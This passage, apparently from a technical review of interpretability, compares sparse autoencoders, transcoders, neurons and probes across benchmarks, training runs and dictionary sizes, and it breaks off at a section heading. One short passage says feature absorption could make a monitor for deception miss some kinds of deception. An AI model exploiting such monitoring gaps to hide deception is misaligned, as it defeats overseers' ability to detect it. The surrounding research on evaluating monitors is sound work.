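Suppose that 90 per cent of meaningful features pass a test, and so do 87 per cent of meaningless ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a feature is meaningful by only 1.03, which is almost no evidence for the feature and none against it. The results for random dictionaries and random models follow this pattern. They weaken the case researchers have made from high scores, but they don't show how many features in a trained dictionary are meaningful.

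Neither group of researchers rejects sparse autoencoders as a method. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from trained transformers than from random ones, and their entropy results suggest a difference.

The synthetic results are stronger evidence against the dictionaries themselves, because in those tests the dictionaries contained the wrong directions. How far this carries over to language models depends on how many concepts the models represent, how often each occurs and how much they overlap, and nobody knows any of these. If the pattern carries over, features for common concepts deserve more trust than features for rare ones.

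*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared several standard scores with how well dictionaries recovered the true features, using 35 dictionaries trained on the SynthSAEBench data and one perfect dictionary built from the correct answers. Probing did reasonably well, as dictionaries with better recovery tended to score higher. The rank correlations were between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that involved features the dictionaries could be expected to learn. But on the easiest tasks, almost every dictionary was over 99 per cent accurate when the classifier could use 16 features, even though the match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

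Another score measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when researchers remove the features linked to a misleading correlation, such as one between sex and profession. The perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On real activations, one version of the score fell as training went on, as if an untrained dictionary were better.

Chanin's results are compatible with those of Korznikov and colleagues, because a probing score can rise with recovery among trained dictionaries and still be fairly high for a partly random one. Chanin estimated that two single measurements on the five-dataset probing test must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the trained dictionary and the Frozen Decoder was 0.029, so that test may be too noisy to show a small advantage. A newer version with 113 datasets can detect differences of 0.004.

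The interpretability and causal editing scores have not been checked in this way, because they require real language and the synthetic features have no meanings to describe. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders either, although they say the same baselines would work for transcoders. We therefore do not know how well an attribution graph built from partly random features would score.

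## Comparisons with raw neurons and simple probes

A dictionary takes a lot of computation to train and leaves part of every activation in the error term. A model's own neurons need no extra training and leave no error, so a dictionary is worth training only if it does something that neurons can't. For a concept that researchers can already name, an even simpler option is to collect examples and fit a single direction to the raw activations.

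In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with raw neurons, keeping only the neurons with the strongest activations on each token and setting the rest to zero. With the same number of active units, both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better than these thresholded neurons and did less harm to the model's predictions. Several groups revisited the comparison with neurons in 2026.

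### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that Ameisen and colleagues thresholded the neurons but never ran their circuit tracing on them. Arora's team did so with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using a standard test of subject–verb agreement in which the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

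Arora and colleagues scored each neuron's contribution to this preference on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring neurons, and fixed all the others at their average activations. If the circuit is good, the preference should remain, and it should disappear when the circuit's neurons are fixed instead. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 scored almost perfectly on both tests. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller for the same accuracy. In both cases the attention heads kept running, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

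Earlier comparisons favoured dictionaries partly because researchers counted the entries of the MLP layer's output as neurons. That output has no privileged basis, and the matrix $W_2$ has already mixed the actual neurons together in it. Switching to the actual neurons, the activations before $W_2$, made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

A better scoring method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It freezes the nonlinear steps, much as an attribution graph does, so one backward pass scores every neuron. It also halves the credit wherever the model multiplies two quantities. If the quantities are 3 and 4, the usual rule of multiplying each value by its gradient credits 12 to each, for a total of 24, although their product is 12. Halving gives each 6, so the scores add up to the product.

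Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example on the chat version of the same model. Their method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed "Texas", for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

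The intermediate "Texas" step also turned up in a different model with different units, which is good evidence for it. But the diagram depends on human choices at least as much as one made of features does. The researchers selected 23 of 257 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and even so the "Dallas" group contains a neuron described as mainly about Houston, and "say Austin" contains one for words ending in "un". On the agreement task, after they pruned both neurons and connections, a circuit that preserved 80 per cent of the preference still had about 100,000 connections. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their results show that researchers don't need a dictionary to find a small set of units that controls a behaviour, but not that each of those units has one meaning.

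### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons work this well, transcoders may have been relearning them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests this by comparing the weights of 13 open transcoders with those of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they imitate.

The MLP layers in these models are gated, so each neuron's activation is a product of two readings of the input $x$:

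$$a_i = \sigma(w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot x)\,(w^{\text{up}}_i \cdot x).$$

The first factor is large only when the gate reading is positive, while the second can have either sign, so a neuron's activation can be strongly positive on one kind of text and strongly negative on another. The neuron responds mainly to the direction $w^{\text{up}}_i + w^{\text{gate}}_i$ when its activation is strongly positive, and to $w^{\text{up}}_i - w^{\text{gate}}_i$ when it is strongly negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat these two "poles" as separate units.

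They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder vector closely matches one of these directions and its decoder vector closely matches what the same neuron writes to the residual stream. The threshold for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the transcoder. Unrelated directions in spaces this large would almost never reach this threshold.

In the late layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model tested, with 1 billion weights, neuron features were 6 per cent of the dictionary but 58 per cent of all feature activations. For the 27-billion-weight model, the figures were 37 and 83 per cent. The shares of activations are higher because neuron features are active over ten times as often as other features. In attribution graphs, neuron features also made up roughly 40 per cent or more of the nodes in the last third of the layers. They were much less common in early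 layers.

A sparse feature that nearly copies a neuron can still improve on it. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical feature of this kind was active about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same contexts, so it may have a narrower meaning.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP layer, which are matrices that describe how a small change in the input would change the output. Their similarity was about 0.3 out of 1, which is a poor match. The features that copy neurons also reached about 0.3 on their own, while the other features reached about 0.05, so nearly all the agreement comes from the copied neurons. Attribution graphs trace effects through the transcoder's weights, and these results suggest that many of those effects differ from the layer's own, even if the outputs are similar.

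Shabalin and Piotrowski first confirmed Anthropic's result on replacement. When they kept only the strongest neurons and changed nothing else, Gemma 3 4B's predictions became much worse than with a transcoder. They then trained a single matrix to correct the output of the neurons they had kept. With this correction, neurons disturbed the predictions less than transcoders did, although their reconstruction error was still higher. The comparison somewhat favors neurons, because the correction was trained partly on the quality of the model's predictions, while a transcoder usually learns only to reconstruct. Still, it shows that a good part of a transcoder's advantage in reconstruction makes no difference to what the model predicts.

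Transcoders do better with narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the unit that best detected each phrase. The best neurons scored 0.988 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, but the passage that activated each chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, it did 75.6 per cent of the time. A neuron can evidently separate the test examples without having much to do with the phrase.

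Transcoder features also score better than neurons on weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski used an automated test of how easily a language model can tell one unit's example passages from another's. Neurons and transcoder features scored about the same on their strongest examples, but neurons scored lower when the examples came from the full range of activations. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer, and transcoder features that combined two to four neurons matched the concept "red" more cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such combinations as units.

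### Was superposition the wrong diagnosis?

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI, had long accepted superposition. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that the field misread its original evidence and that researchers can study neurons directly.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Its most famous polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In another well-known case, which Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, a car feature fed into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" in those neurons for later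 layers to recover. On re-examination, Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination.

Cammarata blames the confusing last layer of InceptionV1 on the network's architecture and on weak tools. He retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for each kind. This counts against the idea that networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, which predicts that the smallest versions would do so most.

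He mostly attributes the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one concept comes to detect neighbouring ones too. One neuron began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself". That phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last of these would think them unrelated.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how many weak activations he includes and what he counts as a single thing. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job,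 almost any set of meanings with a plausible history could too.

The November companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more systematic tests. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which the neurons in each MLP layer are divided into groups called experts and a router selects a few experts for each token.

Tigges and colleagues first tested pruning by setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the selected experts' neuron activations to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced the small circuits around each neuron, recording which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, and grouped these circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were polysemantic by this test as well.

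For the third test, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A second model used the descriptions to tell random text from passages that activated a neuron, with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since even a vague description such as "boats" would pick out the Titanic neuron's passages. In a harder version, the researchers removed a neuron's activations and substituted ones that a model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The descriptions also helped the researchers write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

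Another approach is to interpret a neuron by its output instead of by what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The triggers look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This result alone does not contradict the superposition hypothesis, under which concepts that share neurons should rarely occur together.

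The discussion under *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds that a neuron might only look polysemantic because the observer lacks the concept it tracks. To someone who had never heard of entropy, a neuron that tracked it would seem to respond to a strange mixture of events, including two gases mixing.

Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting models to compress concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The residual stream needs compression more, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, neurons could replace transcoders, but researchers would still need dictionaries or something similar for the residual stream, which has no neurons to read.

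Critics of the Goodfire studies doubt the evidence and its scope. Christopher Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the pruning test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Needing a smaller share of its neurons therefore doesn't make a large model easier to read. These results are compatible with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed, since choosing between "is" and "are" requires far less of a model than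 predicting ordinary text.

Goodfire's figure also leaves out an expert that is active on every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from the headline 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert a limited range of tokens. Nobody has yet run this check on the model Goodfire used.

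*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that researchers want interpretability mainly for behaviour they did not expect, so success on familiar text is weak evidence that a method is useful. Better tests would use gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. An explanation should also tell researchers more than they would learn by reading the prompt. Finding that a Titanic neuron is active on a passage about the Titanic does not meet that standard. The post offers no experiment, but transcoders did struggle with the disguised request for password-stealing software, where error nodes hid nearly everything. Neurons leave no such error, though their descriptions may fail just as badly on unfamiliar text.

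### Probes and directions for known concepts

When researchers know what they are looking for, they can train a probe. The usual kind is a logistic regression, which takes an activation $h$ and estimates the probability that a concept is present as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}.$$

Training fits the direction $w$ and the constant $c$ to labelled examples. To use a dictionary for the same task, researchers train the classifier on feature activations instead of $h$, often using only the few features that best separate the examples.

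In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAEs with logistic regression on raw activations across 113 classification tasks and found no advantage for SAEs. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the comparison to neurons, which matched or beat all eight transcoders they tried.

Some other studies found that SAE classifiers did better than ordinary probes. Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of baseline. One positive result on Gemma models compared SAE classifiers with a probe that used only the last token's activation. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probe a learned weighting over all the tokens, the SAE's apparent advantage was much smaller. The studies also differ in other ways, so the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

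In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on SAE features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples. The team made SAE research a lower priority, but the company still released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

Simple directions also do well at steering. One of the simplest, the difference in means, is the average activation on texts in the target language minus the average on other texts. This difference is then added to the model's activations. On CLaS-Bench, which scores both the language and the relevance of the answers, this method scored 84.5 with raw activations of Llama 3.1 8B and 42.3 with SAE features. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two versions used different layers, 20 and 25, because these were the best available settings for each. The SAE dictionary may therefore be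 responsible for only part of the gap. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that SAEs also do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, another steering benchmark.

It isn't surprising that a probe usually outperforms a dictionary, since the probe is trained on the labels and can use any direction in the space, while the dictionary has a fixed list of directions learned without labels. The probe's higher accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations and that the dictionary is not the best tool for extracting it, but it is little evidence about which units the model uses. Recall the model whose state is three numbers and whose output does not depend on the first. The state is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B, so a probe trained to tell A from B would rely mostly on the first number, where the difference is largest. The probe would be perfectly accurate even though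 that number has no effect on the output.

Defenders of SAEs reply that this is the wrong comparison. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so someone must already have thought of the concept. An SAE instead provides a list of candidate concepts that researchers can browse and reuse across investigations.

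This is a good argument for using a dictionary instead of probes, but a weaker one for using it instead of neurons, which also come without labels. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods. To be worth training for an open-ended search, a dictionary would have to find concepts that no neuron isolates. The two-word phrases show that such concepts exist, but researchers could count them only because they had chosen the phrases beforehand.

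## Comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes and training runs

A feature might be a unit that the model uses, or it might be a product of how researchers trained the dictionary. One way to find out is to train a second dictionary on the same activations and see whether the feature reappears. If a model computes with a fixed set of concepts and dictionaries find them, a dictionary's size and random starting values should matter little. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones).

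### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often use several features for a concept that a smaller dictionary represents with one, which is called feature splitting. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and looked for a feature of the model's CLT that was active on all twelve, as a general "say 'during'" feature would be. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features seemed to get narrower as the CLT got larger. Each feature may still have a sensible meaning, such as one kind of context in which "during" comes next. But because different prompts activate different features, it is hard to study whether a mechanism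 generalizes across prompts.

Absorption is a worse problem, because a feature that looks general fails to activate in some cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it with the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a feature was active on most words that begin with S and detected them with an F1 of 0.81. But it was not active on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe found the letter in the activation. A narrower feature for "short" was active instead.

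The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$ of length 1, so the activation on the word "short" is $a + b$. An honest description uses two features with activations of 1 each. But "short" always begins with S, so the dictionary can give its "short" feature the combined direction and switch the general feature off:

$$1\,a + 1\,b \;=\; a + b \;=\; \sqrt2\,\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

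Both descriptions are exact, but the second uses one active feature instead of two, and its total activation is 1.41 instead of 2, so a penalty on either quantity favors it. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one could occur only together with another, the autoencoder's version of the more general feature did not activate when the specific one was active.

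In Gemma, the direction of the "short" feature contained about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as the general feature did, but its activation was about five times as strong, which made up for the difference. Setting the "short" feature to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for the letter S, but had almost no effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction. In a circuit traced on this word, the spelling would therefore appear to come from a "short" feature, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the feature carried a second concept.

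Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of open ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. They consider their count conservative because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed concept. The danger is clearest in monitoring, where a feature that seems to detect deception could fail to activate on the kinds of deception that have their own features.

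### What a larger dictionary adds

To compare dictionaries of different sizes, Leask and colleagues moved features from one to another, a method they call stitching. They used eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. If adding a feature from the larger dictionary lowers the smaller one's reconstruction error, the feature adds information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

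Testing every combination of features would take too long, so the researchers used cosine similarity to identify new ones. In GPT-2, features from the larger dictionary whose similarity to every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7 tended to lower the reconstruction error when added to it, and these were classed as new. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary had no counterpart in the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest match had a similarity of only about 0.3. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and larger ones do more than divide the same concepts more finely.

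Some features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those features. Suppose a model stores three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary could have nine features, one for each coloured shape, and use only one to represent a blue square. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary because fewer of its features are active at a time, even though separate colour and shape features are simpler units.

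Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features, treating each direction as an activation. The meta-SAE described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 units. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Absorption would produce the last of these. GPT-4o-mini, given only the descriptions of a feature's components, picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

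This is good evidence that the directions share parts, but weaker evidence that the features are nothing more than those parts, because the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The rest could include something specific to Einstein that the model uses as a unit.

### Training runs that differ only in their random start

Some dependence on dictionary size might be tolerable because size is a choice, but dependence on the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights, is harder to justify. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

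The features of a dictionary have no fixed order, so the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximise their total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both results paired it with the same feature and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even across nine training runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries.

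Features that recurred in more training runs had better labels on average, but some that did not recur were also easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary probably misses many features that another run would have found. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be treated as a list of the features a model actually uses.

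In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied which features fail to recur across training runs. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted the other runs containing a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs. About half the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and a tenth were unstable, reappearing in 5 per cent or fewer. This rate of recurrence is much higher than in Pythia, but the dictionaries were half the size, the model and type of activation differed, and only the decoder directions had to match.

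Removing a random set of stable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more unstable features to make up for their lower frequency. Unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, punctuation and capitals.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs, taken together, covered much the same region of the activation space. In a synthetic test, 80 features with unrelated directions recurred almost perfectly, while 20 that shared a single plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. A feature's absence from a second dictionary therefore does not prove that the dictionary has lost the information, because it may cover the same region with a different, equally valid set of directions.

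Agreement between runs is a useful control because it shows that a feature does not depend on the random initialization. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though labels for the random model's features could still score well. Stability distinguished the trained model from the random one, which the interpretability scores used by Heap and colleagues had mostly failed to do.

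Agreement between dictionaries does not show that the model uses a feature. Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, are the same every time they are computed from the same data, but they are not necessarily the model's concepts. Dictionaries trained with the same method also share its biases. If sparsity favours absorbing "starts with S" into a feature for "short", every run may produce a general "starts with S" feature that fails to activate on "short". As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, recurrence also does not confirm what a feature means. A feature could recur in every run and be mislabelled each time.

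### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg of Cornell University argued in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) that these differences are to be expected if models do have a fixed set of units. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ "atoms" out of a very large number $M$. They prove that if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ features must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

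Their example is a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins one word, "sidewalktree", for both. The word is efficient as long as the two appear together. But describing a tree on its own takes "sidewalktree" plus a second word to cancel the sidewalk, so separate words are better once the two appear apart.

Real dictionaries have fewer features than there are atoms. The *recovery principle* describes which atoms they should find. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and the atoms are ranked from most to least common, a dictionary with $m$ features recovers atom $i$ whenever

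$$p_i \;\ge\; C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)}.$$

Here $p_{(j)}$ is the frequency of the $j$-th most common atom, and $C$ is a constant. The theorem guarantees recovery only for atoms that are common relative to the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary. If frequency is inversely proportional to the square of rank, a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many atoms. But simulations recovered far more than the theorem guarantees.

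Peng and colleagues derived three predictions: many features of small dictionaries should reappear in all larger ones, dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features common in both sets of texts, and large enough dictionaries should contain both general and specific features. They tested these predictions with TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that software can compare texts by meaning.

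About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in each of the five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15 per cent and usually about 1 per cent.

| Source | Model | What differed | Features | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Seed | 32,768 | 42% |
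| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Seed | about 131,000 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Seed | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | Size | 4,096, against five larger sizes | 69–73% |
| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | Training text | 16,384 | 26–59% |

For the third prediction, the researchers tracked features for words that begin with "a". In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature was active on 96 per cent of the "ab" words and 99 per cent of the "as" words. With 2,048 features, the best general feature covered only 24 and 39 per cent, because narrower features covered many of the words instead. With 131,072 features, a general feature again covered 95 and 98 per cent, alongside separate features for "ab" and "as". On this account, splitting is a temporary effect of increasing dictionary size.

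Size may explain less of the general feature's return than this suggests. The two largest dictionaries also had 128 active features per text, compared with 32 or 64 in the smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the small dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. They acknowledge that too strict a limit on active features may be the main cause of splitting.

Much of this is compatible with the earlier findings, since Leask and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries keep many old features and add new ones. The 70 per cent is a share of the small dictionary and amounts to nearly 3,000 features, about 2 per cent of the largest one. It is little evidence about the rest of the largest dictionary, where the theory would lead us to expect dictionaries trained with different seeds to differ most, because dictionaries recover rare atoms last.

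Researchers disagree about which features are most basic. Leask and colleagues describe features of a large dictionary as sums of features from a small one. Peng and colleagues instead break up features of a small dictionary into features from a larger one. For example, they split a "transform" feature from a dictionary of 4,096 features into features for the word itself, the *Transformers* films and toys, electrical transformers and mathematical transformations. Both approaches work, because "blue square" is roughly "blue" plus "square", and "blue" is roughly the average of "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle". Being able to break up a feature therefore does not show that its parts are more basic. Peng and colleagues use the features of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for the most basic features, which assumes part of what they want to show.

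Their theory offers a way to decide, since the true atoms should give the sparsest exact description. But the recovery principle applies only to dictionaries that come close to the best possible reconstruction for their size. In synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, several standard designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features, so ordinary training may fall well short of the reconstruction quality the principle requires.

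Embedding models are also an easier case for studying meaning than a model partway through predicting a word. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next test. Chanin and colleagues measured more absorption there as dictionaries widened from about 16,000 to 65,000 features. The theory attributes this to dictionaries with too few active features, so a test would have to increase dictionary size and the number of active features together.

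### Concepts that occupy a plane or a curve

Some disagreements between dictionaries might have no right answer, because each feature is a single direction and a concept may need several. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation divides it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. A feature combining latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two vary independently, as would one combining dog breeds that never occur together.

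"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looked for irreducible features by grouping dictionary directions by similarity and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for months and for years of the twentieth century. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that those models use such circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

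A sparse dictionary handles a circle badly. Two perpendicular directions and their opposites would describe every point exactly, but most points would need two active features. The penalty favours many directions spaced around the circle, with one active at a time. With $m$ evenly spaced directions, the worst point lies halfway between two of them, and the share of its squared length that one feature misses is

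$$\sin^2(\pi/m).$$

Seven directions leave an error of 19 per cent there, and 70 leave 0.2 per cent. A larger dictionary can always divide the circle more finely, and nothing determines where the first direction goes. Features would therefore keep splitting as dictionaries grew, and runs with different seeds would disagree, even if the model's representation were perfectly definite. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this tiling of a curved surface, or manifold, from capturing it with a small group of features that spans the whole space containing it.

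The weekday circle may be less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues had found that early hours shift a day's activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as if positions between days represented times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between.

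Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states, one for each day of the week, that happen to lie on a circle. If so, seven features would be a reasonable description, though a list of them would leave out the order of the days. The model could represent other quantities, such as the number of characters in a line, differently.

### Nested dictionaries

If concepts exist at several levels of generality, a dictionary might need levels too. Ameisen and colleagues call current dictionaries "flat" and mention Matryoshka autoencoders as a possible remedy. In these, the earlier parts of the dictionary must reconstruct the input without the later ones.

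The word "short" shows why this could reduce absorption. Suppose the first part has room for a "starts with S" feature but not for a "short" feature, and the activation is again $a + b$. If the "starts with S" feature is inactive, the first part reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If it is active, the error falls to 1. In an ordinary dictionary, the general feature can be inactive on "short" without raising the error, because the "short" feature also reconstructs the general feature's share. Here its absence raises the loss, because the first part is scored without the "short" feature. The drawback is that "short" now takes two active features, which leaves fewer for everything else at the same L0.

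HierarchicalTopK, a related design that trains one dictionary to reconstruct each activation with several different numbers of active features, shows a similar trade-off. In the GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, it raised the share of stable features from 52 to 72 per cent and cut the share of unstable features from 10 to 3 per cent, but explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876. An ordinary L1 dictionary had a higher share of stable features, at 81 per cent, but a lower explained variance, at 0.833.

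Nested dictionaries are more stable, but it is still unclear whether they find the right features. In the synthetic tests, where the true features were known, Matryoshka dictionaries ranked first in one group's comparison and last in another's. Peng and colleagues doubt that dictionaries need built-in levels, because their largest ordinary dictionaries already had separate features for "Music", "Jazz" and "John Coltrane".

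## Experiments that change features and watch the output

A feature that recurs in every dictionary may still have no effect on what the model does. To test this, researchers change the feature's activation during a run and record the effect on later features and the output. This test matters even more for circuits, because an attribution graph is only a hypothesis about the original model.

### How to edit a feature

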